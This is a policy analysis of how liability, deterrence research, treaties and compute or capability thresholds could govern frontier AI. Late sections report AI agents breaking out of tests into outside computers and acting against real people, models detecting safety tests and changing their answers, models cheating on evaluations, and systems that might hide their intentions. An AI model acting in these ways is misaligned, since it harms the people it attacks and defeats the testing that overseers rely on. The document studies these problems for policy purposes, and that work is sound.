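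An agreement between the United States and China would remove much of this disadvantage, and rivals have made such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991. It took effect in 1994, after the Soviet Union had broken up, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in its first few years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Their plan would give the United States and China equal vetoes, and each country would also rely on its own spies and satellites.

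Training runs are harder to count than missiles because, from outside, a data centre used to train a forbidden model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Neither the United States nor China would want foreign inspectors in its military computing facilities. Scher and colleagues propose less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, asylum for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours. But both countries would have to agree to each of these emergency inspections, so either could block one on its own territory.

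The agreement would be best protected against cheating if leaders on both sides believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, because they would then have little reason to build it in secret. A leader who expected it to bring military dominance would have a strong reason to cheat and would suspect the other side of doing the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in 2025 neither government was worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows, although each year of delay leaves more chips to find and makes a dangerous model cheaper to train.

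## Whether damages can deter harms larger than the company

Licences and bans appeal to people who think no award of damages could deter a catastrophe. The economic argument for this view comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no further reason to be careful. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

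A precaution that cuts the chance of a $10 trillion harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to society. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so under strict liability the precaution is worth at most $500 million to it. The developer would not spend $1 billion on the precaution, although society would gain ten times that amount.

The leading developers are now worth more than $500 billion. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading on November 19, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which puts SpaceX at about $1.95 trillion. OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion in a funding round that was still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

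| Company | Approximate value | Most the precaution is worth to it | Share of its value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative developer | $500 billion | $500 million | 5% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | $1.25 billion | 12.5% |
| Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $1.75 billion | 17.5% |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | $1.95 billion | 19.5% |

These shares change with the stock market. OpenAI's share would have been 8.5% in the spring, when investors valued it at $852 billion (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round*, 2026). In September it sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but some investors then cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI companies (Dina, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, 2026).

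Market value measures what shareholders could lose, which is what matters for deterrence, but it is a poor guide to what victims could collect. *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* (Singh, 2026) puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. If a disaster bankrupted the company, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would compete with victims for whatever was left. Insurance would help the victims, but companies that could cause more harm than they are worth have little reason to buy enough of it. If OpenAI insured itself against a $10 trillion harm, seven-eighths of the premium would cover losses it would never have to bear.

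A company can also reduce what it stands to lose. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and oil owners began restructuring their businesses to limit their exposure. A developer could similarly put its riskiest tests in a subsidiary with few assets. One of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to parent companies and shareholders, which works to the extent that they have money at stake and can control the risky activity. Nvidia, for example, is worth $3.6 trillion and invested $30 billion in OpenAI. The law normally limits an investor's loss to what it put in, but even if a court could take everything both companies own, it would collect less than half of $10 trillion. Nvidia may also have little say over how OpenAI runs its tests.

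### Courts, borders and irreversible harm

The table assumes that courts would make a developer pay for all the harm it caused, up to everything it owns. But judges sometimes rule that a defendant owed no duty of care because liability would have intolerable consequences for the community. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), which Ramakrishnan cites for this principle, California's highest court held that employers owe no duty to their workers' families to prevent the spread of COVID-19, even though such infections are foreseeable. A developer sued over a pandemic would probably rely on this ruling.

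This reluctance matters most for harms that the company could have paid for. If courts let victims recover only a fifth of a $1 trillion loss, OpenAI would expect to pay $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. But a fifth of a $10 trillion loss is $2 trillion, which would still ruin OpenAI, so its incentives would be the same as if it owed the full amount.

International lawsuits are difficult even when the harm is small. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The dispute raised questions about which country's courts could hear it and which country's law applied. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American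 developer's is unsettled.

A cyberattack that spread through dozens of countries would raise these questions in each of them, including some with weak courts and few insurers. Victims who won at home might be unable to collect from a developer whose assets were abroad. Weil accepts that tort law alone does not solve this problem. A treaty requiring countries, particularly the United States and China, to enforce each other's judgments would help a great deal, but Weil doubts it is feasible.

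Damages can deter harm even when it is irreversible. Courts award money for a death, and a company that expects to pay it has a reason to prevent the death. But irreversible harm takes away the chance to learn. After an ordinary award, other companies can see what carelessness costs, and the company that paid can fix its product. If the first serious accident is a pandemic that kills millions, anything companies learn from it will come too late to save those people.

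Weil also accepts that a catastrophe could leave no working legal system to enforce a judgment. The developer would then expect to pay no damages, however much the company was worth. Its executives would still want to avoid dying, but an executive who cared only about that would ignore the billions of other lives at risk.

### Gambling under threat of insolvency

A hypothetical example shows how tempting it could be to gamble for resurrection, as Ramakrishnan calls it. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and is certain to owe $2 trillion when a lawsuit over an earlier disaster ends. It could rush out a new model that has a 5% chance of adding $1 trillion to its value and a 10% chance of causing a second ruinous disaster. Its shareholders will get nothing if it waits, but launching gives them a 5% chance of keeping $250 billion. A second disaster would cost them nothing more because the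 $2 trillion debt already exceeds the company's value.

The company might behave differently under negligence, because a jury could find that it had taken reasonable care before the first accident. If the chance of that is 50%, shareholders can expect $625 billion if the company waits and about $594 billion if it launches, so it waits. Ramakrishnan adds that reckless behaviour before the trial might turn the jury against the company. But this restraint depends on a reasonable chance of winning. If the company's records show that it was careless, it has as little to lose as it would under strict liability.

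Negligence liability can also encourage more care before the first accident. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the more profitable one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release improves the developer's chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. Its lawyers could argue for more testing as some protection against insolvency.

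The effect is weaker for developers with little to lose. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. The strongest safety programme costs $200 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 0.1%. A 2% chance of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of only $100 million, so the company would not spend $200 million on the programme even if that guaranteed victory in court. Ramakrishnan nevertheless says negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt it. In Shavell's model, too, a company with few enough assets will be negligent. A company worth $50 billion would pay for the programme under either rule, so the choice of rule matters only for companies in between.

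Economists also disagree about whether strict liability or negligence works better near insolvency. Shavell assumes that taking care uses effort rather than money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, strict liability leads to more care than negligence does. Shavell knew that spending on care leaves less to pay victims, but considered the effect unimportant. His judgment seems reasonable for a trillion-dollar company with a safety budget in the hundreds of millions, but not for a start-up that spends much of its capital on safety. In either case, negligence encourages care only if a court can tell whether the company took it.

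### Whether near misses can fill the gap

If Weil's punitive awards after near misses worked perfectly, the size of the catastrophe would no longer matter. In the first example, the precaution is worth $10 billion to society but only $1.25 billion to OpenAI, so punitive damages would have to supply the missing $8.75 billion. If the danger were certain to produce a near miss first, and the victims were certain to sue and win, an award of that size would be enough. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance of a near miss, a 50% chance that anyone notices it and traces it to OpenAI, and a 50% chance that a victim then sues and wins. Only one danger in eight would lead to an award, so the award would have to be $70 billion. If each chance were 20%, it would have to be about $1.1 trillion, nearly everything OpenAI is worth. If the chances were much lower, even bankrupting the company would not be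 enough.

Weil admits that the method works badly if near misses are unlikely, because a developer and insurer confident of avoiding them could rationally take far too much risk. He sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be unlikely. California says OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control, which supports his view for cyberattacks.

Near misses may be much rarer for other dangers. An AI system capable enough to hide its intentions until it could succeed would give little warning. Someone who used a model to plan a biological attack and gave up halfway might injure nobody, so there would be no victim to bring a suit. Even the attack on Hugging Face, which was public and admitted, led to suits that sought no compensation for the victim. Punitive awards might give victims more reason to sue, but only if they know what happened to them.

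The near miss must also have the same causes as the catastrophe. Agents that break out of a test to steal files might also break out and damage a hospital, so better containment would reduce both risks. It would do much less to stop a terrorist from asking a released model for help with a virus. Large punitive awards would also give developers a strong reason to look for cheap fixes that prevent small accidents but leave the larger danger in place, a possibility that Weil concedes. For example, a company might train its agents to avoid every kind of break-in that had led to a lawsuit without changing their underlying tendency to break in. Courts could base the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have reduced the catastrophic risk, but a jury would find that very hard to judge.

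Developers might also try to make accidents harder to trace. Ramakrishnan compares releasing a model's weights with offering access through the company's own servers, which can log what users do. After a cyberattack, victims might be able to use those logs to prove that the attacker had used the model, but they might never be able to prove it if the attacker had downloaded the weights. A developer can therefore reduce its expected damages by choosing the riskier kind of release. A negligence rule weakens this incentive a little, because a jury might find the release itself careless. Punitive damages would strengthen the incentive under either rule, since an accident that might have cost a developer $10 million in compensation could cost it billions.

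The awards would not cover some dangers at all. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to catch up. OpenAI then feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. No court would hold the first company liable for that. Weil also doubts that developers could protect their models from hackers backed by a foreign government, however much they expected to pay in damages for a theft. Weil would accept some direct regulation of open models and security.

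### How large a harm liability can reach

California's and New York's frontier AI laws treat an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion of damage, and OpenAI's target valuation is 1,250 times that. Insolvency is therefore not a serious obstacle to deterring the largest developers from causing harms of a few billion dollars, or even $100 billion. Proving who caused the harm and persuading a judge to allow such a large claim are bigger problems. But a start-up worth $5 billion could be unable to pay damages for the same accidents.

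Even the leading developers would start to be unable to pay for the full harm somewhere between a few hundred billion dollars and about $2 trillion, depending on their share prices and how much of the loss courts let victims recover. For a $10 trillion harm, compensatory damages under strict liability would provide only an eighth to a fifth of the incentive they should for prevention, assuming every victim can sue and win. They would provide no incentive to prevent a disaster that the courts would not survive. Punitive damages could help deter larger harms when the danger produces frequent, traceable near misses, as agents breaking into computers seem to. They would help much less with a pandemic or a system that hides its intentions.

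Even a weak incentive can lead a company to pay for a cheap precaution. OpenAI would spend $50 million on a test that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, because the test would be worth $1.25 billion to it. It would not accept a delay that reduced the risk by the same amount but cost it $5 billion in lost sales, even though the delay would be worth $10 billion to society.

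## Whether companies respond to lawsuits and prosecutions

OpenAI would pay for that $50 million test only if its managers weighed expected damages roughly as an economist would. They might not, because a lawsuit can take years and the people who took the risk may have left before it ends. A company racing its rivals may also treat damages as a cost of staying ahead. If so, punishing developers after incidents deters them less than a calculation of expected damages suggests, even when they can easily pay. None of the chatbot death cases or the suits over the Hugging Face attack has reached a verdict, so most of the evidence comes from other fields.

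### Getting caught and getting punished

In 2013 Daniel Nagin, a professor of public policy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed decades of research on criminal deterrence. His later summary, *Deterrence*, concludes that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment. One found that Californians with two convictions for serious crimes, who risked 25 years or more for a third, had an arrest rate about 20% lower than people who had been tried for a second serious crime but convicted of a lesser offense. Another found that much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two more found no convincing evidence that teenagers offended less once they were old enough to be sentenced as adults. In the fifth, a randomized trial, the near-certain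 prospect of a short jail stay gave people a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines.

The severity of a penalty probably matters more to a frontier developer than to these offenders. In one of the studies of teenagers, young men thought their risk of jail for stealing a car rose by only 5.2 percentage points when they legally became adults, whereas a developer's lawyers would notice a new penalty at once. Nagin's argument is also mainly about lengthening sentences that are already long. The $1 million maximum under California's SB 53 is tiny for a company worth over a trillion dollars, so this research is no reason to keep it that low.

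The finding about detection applies better to frontier AI. Even a large penalty does little to deter a developer that expects nobody to notice the harm. OpenAI has told dozens of organisations that its agents got into their computers, and some might never have found out otherwise.

### Companies that break the law

There is less research on companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) combined studies of offences such as price-fixing, pollution and breaches of workplace safety rules. It estimated separate effects for laws, punitive sanctions and regulatory policy, which includes inspections. The table gives the average effects from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive figure means less offending.

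| What the studies examined | Estimates combined | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 0.02 standard deviations | About 0 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policy, comparing groups of companies | 8 | 0.87 standard deviations | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy, correlations | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
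| Several measures together | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

The result for punitive sanctions is consistent with either no effect or a modest one. The correlation for several measures used together is statistically significant, but even that would account for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Regulation appears either very effective or ineffective, depending on how the studies measured it.

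The same four researchers led a second review two years later, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 estimates from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly deterred companies, and its effect was inconsistent. Combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The two reviews presumably share many studies, so together they provide weaker support than reviews by two separate teams would.

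The studies behind these reviews are too weak to show that punishing AI companies is pointless. Regulators tend to punish the worst offenders, so a comparison at one point in time can make punishment look ineffective, or even harmful, when it works. Other flaws make punishment look more effective than it is. Simpson and colleagues found stronger deterrence in the less rigorous studies, and some of the studies they included measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

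The punishments were also usually mild. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders generally face little risk of detection, and that fines are often smaller than the harm. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies that followed companies over time, reports that companies rarely face criminal sanctions. Many companies offended occasionally and some did so chronically. In the earliest research of this kind, Edwin Sutherland traced 70 American corporations over an average of 45 years and found that most had broken the law at least once. Large companies can evidently survive a long series of penalties. But this evidence comes from weak enforcement, so we can infer very little from it about how a chief executive would behave if prison were a serious possibility.

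### Doctors and manufacturers

Civil liability has a somewhat better record. In *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, Schwartz (1994) rejected the strong claim that tort law deters as thoroughly as economists' models predict, but accepted the moderate claim that it deters a meaningful amount.

The best figure in Schwartz's review comes from New York hospitals. Patients in some regions of the state brought malpractice claims up to five times as often as in others. Extrapolating from these differences, Harvard researchers estimated that liability had reduced negligent injuries by about 30%. The estimate is shaky, and one of the researchers had earlier called the effect "fairly modest". Anaesthesia is a clearer example. In 1985, largely because of malpractice claims, Harvard's hospitals adopted a careful system for monitoring patients under anaesthetic. Accidents fell sharply, the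 national society of anaesthesiologists issued guidelines the next year, and many insurers later cut their premiums.

Van Rooij and Brownlee were more sceptical in *Does Tort Deter?* (2021), which examined reviews of research on several kinds of liability and found conclusive evidence of deterrence only for company directors' liability to shareholders. Much of the research on medical liability tests what happens when a state caps damages. If liability makes doctors careful, care should get worse after a cap. Six of eight studies of caps on non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, found no link with the quality of care, and neither did five of six studies of caps on total damages.

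A newer study did find an effect. Bernard Black and a co-author looked at five states that capped non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005 and compared the change in patient safety there with the change in other states. Safety generally fell after the caps, according to an abstract posted by the consumer group Public Citizen. The published version, *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), also links caps to more preventable injuries in hospitals. The method is better than a comparison at one point in time, but this is only one study, and a larger number found no effect.

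How doctors respond to liability may also be a poor guide to how AI companies would. Schwartz points out that most doctors have insurance whose price does not depend on their own record, so a cap on damages changes little for each doctor. Many large manufacturers have no insurance and pay for their own accidents. A frontier developer would likewise pay for most of a catastrophe itself.

Evidence about how manufacturers respond to liability comes mainly from surveys. In the late 1980s the Conference Board, a business research group, sent questionnaires to 2,000 chief executives, of whom about 270 replied. Liability they had experienced had led 35% of the companies to make products safer and 36% to drop product lines. Liability they only anticipated had led 19% to make products safer and 11% to drop lines. The low response rate makes the exact percentages unreliable, and executives may overstate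 their safety improvements. But the weaker response to anticipated liability is worrying for frontier AI, because developers have faced many suits over suicides but none over a pandemic.

Liability may also affect when a company acts rather than whether it does. A study of the car industry that Schwartz discusses found that verdicts sped up design changes that carmakers would probably have made eventually for commercial reasons. It also analysed 38 years of road deaths and could not show that product liability was a major cause of improvement. For an AI company that releases several models a year, making a change a year sooner could still prevent a lot of harm.

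### Reputation and internal documents

A company can lose much more from bad publicity than from a judgment. In a 1993 study of companies accused of fraud, Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found that damage to reputation made up most of the loss. Ramakrishnan cites this study to support the view that reputational harm deters companies more than the money they pay in lawsuits. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price from its first-day close would cost its shareholders $17.5 billion, while the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

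Fraud, however, gives customers and business partners a reason to leave. Schwartz observes that market pressure matters little when the victim has no dealings with the company. Similarly, Karpoff, Lott and Eric Wehrly found in 2005 that companies that committed environmental violations lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which left little sign of a separate penalty to reputation. A developer whose agents attack strangers may be more like a polluter than a fraudster. Two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI was seeking a much higher valuation than it had in the spring. Its value might have risen further without the attack, but investors did not abandon it.

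Lawsuits can also damage a company's reputation by exposing what happened inside it. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that negligence suits do this better than strict liability suits. To prove carelessness, a plaintiff must find out which precautions the company considered, who objected and why managers went ahead, while a plaintiff can win under strict liability without this information. Research on car recalls supports part of the argument, since lawyers for injured people have sometimes found the evidence that led to a recall.

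Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force, but thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good claim pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Plaintiffs may investigate anyway, because evidence of bad behaviour can win them punitive damages. Adam Raine's parents allege that Altman moved a model's launch up to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day, squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly and the model passed.

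*The Washington Post* had reported the hurried testing in July 2024, a year before the Raines sued, so not everything in a complaint is new. But a lawsuit lets plaintiffs demand documents and question people under oath. Much of that evidence becomes public only at trial, and a company can often avoid a trial by settling, as Character.AI did with Megan Garcia.

### What the chatbot companies changed

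Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their products for children and for users in distress. They announced these changes around the time of lawsuits, but also around the time of press coverage and government action.

| Date | Outside pressure | What the company announced |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI describes a pop-up with a suicide helpline and promises stricter settings for minors |
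| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Three days later, it announces a separate model for teenagers |
| August 4, 2025 | Press reports describe chatbots feeding users' delusions | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks and says it is improving how ChatGPT detects distress |
| August 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | The same day, OpenAI says it will introduce parental controls |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, and bereaved parents testify to the Senate | OpenAI says it will estimate users' ages, then launches the parental controls |
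| October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots, and senators propose banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI says it will stop under-18s from having open-ended chats |

Three of the six announcements came within three days of a lawsuit. The simplest explanation is that the lawsuits prompted them, but parental controls take time to design, so some of the work must have started earlier, perhaps because staff knew about a death or expected a suit, or because journalists had begun asking questions. OpenAI's changes on August 4 came three weeks before the Raines sued.

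Character.AI's most drastic step, closing open-ended chat to minors, came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Judge Conway let the suit proceed. It also came 16 days after California's governor signed the new law and one day after the senators proposed their ban. For Meta, press coverage and angry senators seem to have been enough to prompt a change. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

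It may not make sense to ask what the lawsuits did by themselves, because the other pressures on the companies would probably have been weaker if nobody had sued. Garcia and Adam Raine's father were among the parents who testified to the Senate, and reporters and legislators took much of their material from these parents' complaints. The suits probably sped up changes that the companies might have made anyway, as happened with cars.

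Any later changes will be even harder to attribute to any one cause. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation of OpenAI, and New York demanded records on subjects including its treatment of minors and older people. As Stan (2026) notes in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, OpenAI had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to look responsible. The changes so far are all announcements, and nobody knows how many injuries the new features have prevented. Families have continued to sue over more recent deaths.

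### Reasons not to look

The disincentive to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes arises because a company's test records can be used against it in court. A developer can use records of thorough testing to argue to a jury that it took care, but a plaintiff may use the same records to prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof that the company knew exposes it to punitive damages.

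As an invented example, suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $500 million of harm, and victims could prove their case only half the time. The developer would expect to pay $5 million in damages. For $1 million, it could investigate the danger and halve the chance of harm, reducing expected harm from $10 million to $5 million. But the investigation would also produce a report that guaranteed victims would win and led juries to double the award. The developer would then face a 1% chance of paying $1 billion, an expected cost of $10 million, plus the $1 million for the investigation. It would save $6 million by not investigating. The report would not hurt a developer that fixed the whole problem. The incentive not to investigate is strongest for dangers that a company can find but only partly remove, as is true of many dangers of frontier AI.

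Strict liability would not solve this. The company's knowledge would still increase punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would be even more damaging, because the company could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan notes that the problem is well known from lawsuits over toxic chemicals. But regulators can require makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods to test or recall their products, whereas American AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to test.

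Evidence that this is already happening in frontier AI is circumstantial. The suits over the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, which gives its rivals a reason to publish less. OpenAI, however, kept disclosing problems with its agents after LASST sued. But outsiders see only the findings that companies publish, so they cannot count the investigations that companies never started.

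One remedy is protected reporting, which lets a company report a danger without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it. American aviation has used it for decades. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not use those reports to punish them. Federal law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages. A narrower rule already covers safety improvements made after someone is harmed. In federal court, plaintiffs generally can't use such improvements, like Character.AI's new settings for minors, to prove that the company had been negligent.

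In the example above, if plaintiffs could not use the report, the developer's expected payments would fall to $2.5 million. Even with the cost of the investigation, the developer would spend less by investigating than by not investigating. But victims would continue to lose half their cases. A company might also send every embarrassing document through the protected channel to keep it from a jury. A legislature could limit the damage by protecting only the report itself, leaving logs and emails available to plaintiffs, and by withdrawing the protection if the company did nothing about what it had found. But the more evidence plaintiffs can still obtain, the less the protection encourages companies to investigate.

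### When the threat works

Punishment after incidents can do more than a little to deter harms like those in the chatbot cases. Deaths and breakdowns recur, families have records of the conversations, and the victims are often customers. Many of the precautions also cost less than the bad publicity. Companies facing these cases changed their products, and the lawsuits probably made them act sooner.

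The claim is much closer to the truth for a danger that has never produced a lawsuit, or that a company can reduce only by waiting. If LASST's dates are right, existing law did not stop OpenAI from resuming its tests in July. A longer pause would certainly have lost it time against its rivals, while a lawsuit was only a possibility. Larger penalties might change that choice, but research on both crime and companies suggests that raising the chance of discovery would deter companies more. OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to wait if it had expected an outsider to check on it that week.

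## Whether regulators can recognise danger in advance

Regulation before deployment works only if someone can tell which models or practices are dangerous before anyone gets hurt. Regulators have two main measures, training compute and capability evaluations. Training compute is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do. Capability evaluations measure ability directly, but they can't be run until the model exists.

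### What a compute threshold measures

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the American laws use 10^26. Legislators chose compute because models trained with more of it generally do better on tests of ability, but their abilities don't change suddenly at either threshold. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how companies train models, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

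By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's compute threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP.

Most of these figures are estimates, because companies rarely publish the real ones. Epoch AI rated only 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the results were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a regulatory threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold, but its test scores suggested 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Regulators can largely solve this problem by making developers report their own figures,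 but working out what those figures imply is harder.

### Why the thresholds drift

As companies spend more, a threshold that once marked the frontier starts to cover models well behind it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates from a trend in which the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest model at any time uses about a tenth of the training compute of the largest model 18 months later. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

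A legislature could keep the list short by raising the threshold. But as algorithms improve, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, an ability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would fit under California's threshold in about eight months. A threshold that rises with the largest models will therefore miss smaller ones that have become just as dangerous, and lowering it to catch them will also cover many harmless models.

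Training after the initial run can also change what a model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1, which works through problems step by step, by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one model. A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model's compute total does not include the compute used to make the stronger one. Such copying may be one reason open models, whose weights anyone can download, have been catching up. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found in July 2026 that two leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025 and did not attribute the change to copying.

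A model's capability also depends on how much computing it uses while working on a task. Evaluators measure this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. The longest tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time went from about 2 hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The models' training compute was unchanged. How dangerous a model is therefore depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend on running it.

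An early version of California's SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold, as well as any model that its developer could expect to perform as well as one above it. Legislators had removed the second criterion by the summer of 2024. Governor Newsom then objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those the bill covered. The removed criterion would have answered part of his objection, but applying it would have required predicting how well a model would perform.

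### The cyber tests of December 2026

AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no password, and has to take control of the Windows computers in the research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

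| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests. The sample is small, but the result is fairly clear, because a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row.

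Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A rule written in the spring and based on what models could do then would have been out of date by December.

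Even recent tests can seem to disagree. In September the outside evaluator Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In later tests by AISI, the same model broke into a hardened network in every completed run. The evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened" or given the model different amounts of time, so they could both be right. But a regulator who relied on the September result would not have expected AISI's.

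In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. One way to reach that level is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Some hacking dangers can therefore be recognised before a model is released, although the developer was the first to recognise this one.

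### How a test can mislead

An evaluator who stops a model too soon will underestimate what it can do. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that could do eight hours of skilled hacking by itself. The law would not have applied to the best models in AISI's study if they were tested with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it would have applied with a limit of 50 million. The law would have to specify the token limit as well as the capability threshold, and officials would need to keep raising the token limit.

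Low limits also distort forecasts. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow 2.8 times in a year at the first rate and nearly six times at the second. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models soon beat the revised trend too.

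Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models can often recognise a safety test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators want instead of acting as it would with real users. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected. A good result on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

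Cheating on an evaluation can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model it examined sometimes tried a forbidden shortcut. According to The Decoder, each model did so in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. AISI checks transcripts by hand before it publishes results, which takes time that a regulator with a release deadline may not have.

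The tests can also be dangerous. In August AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside the test. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. If the law had required AISI's approval before a release, the government would have had to delay new models during the pause or approve them without those tests.

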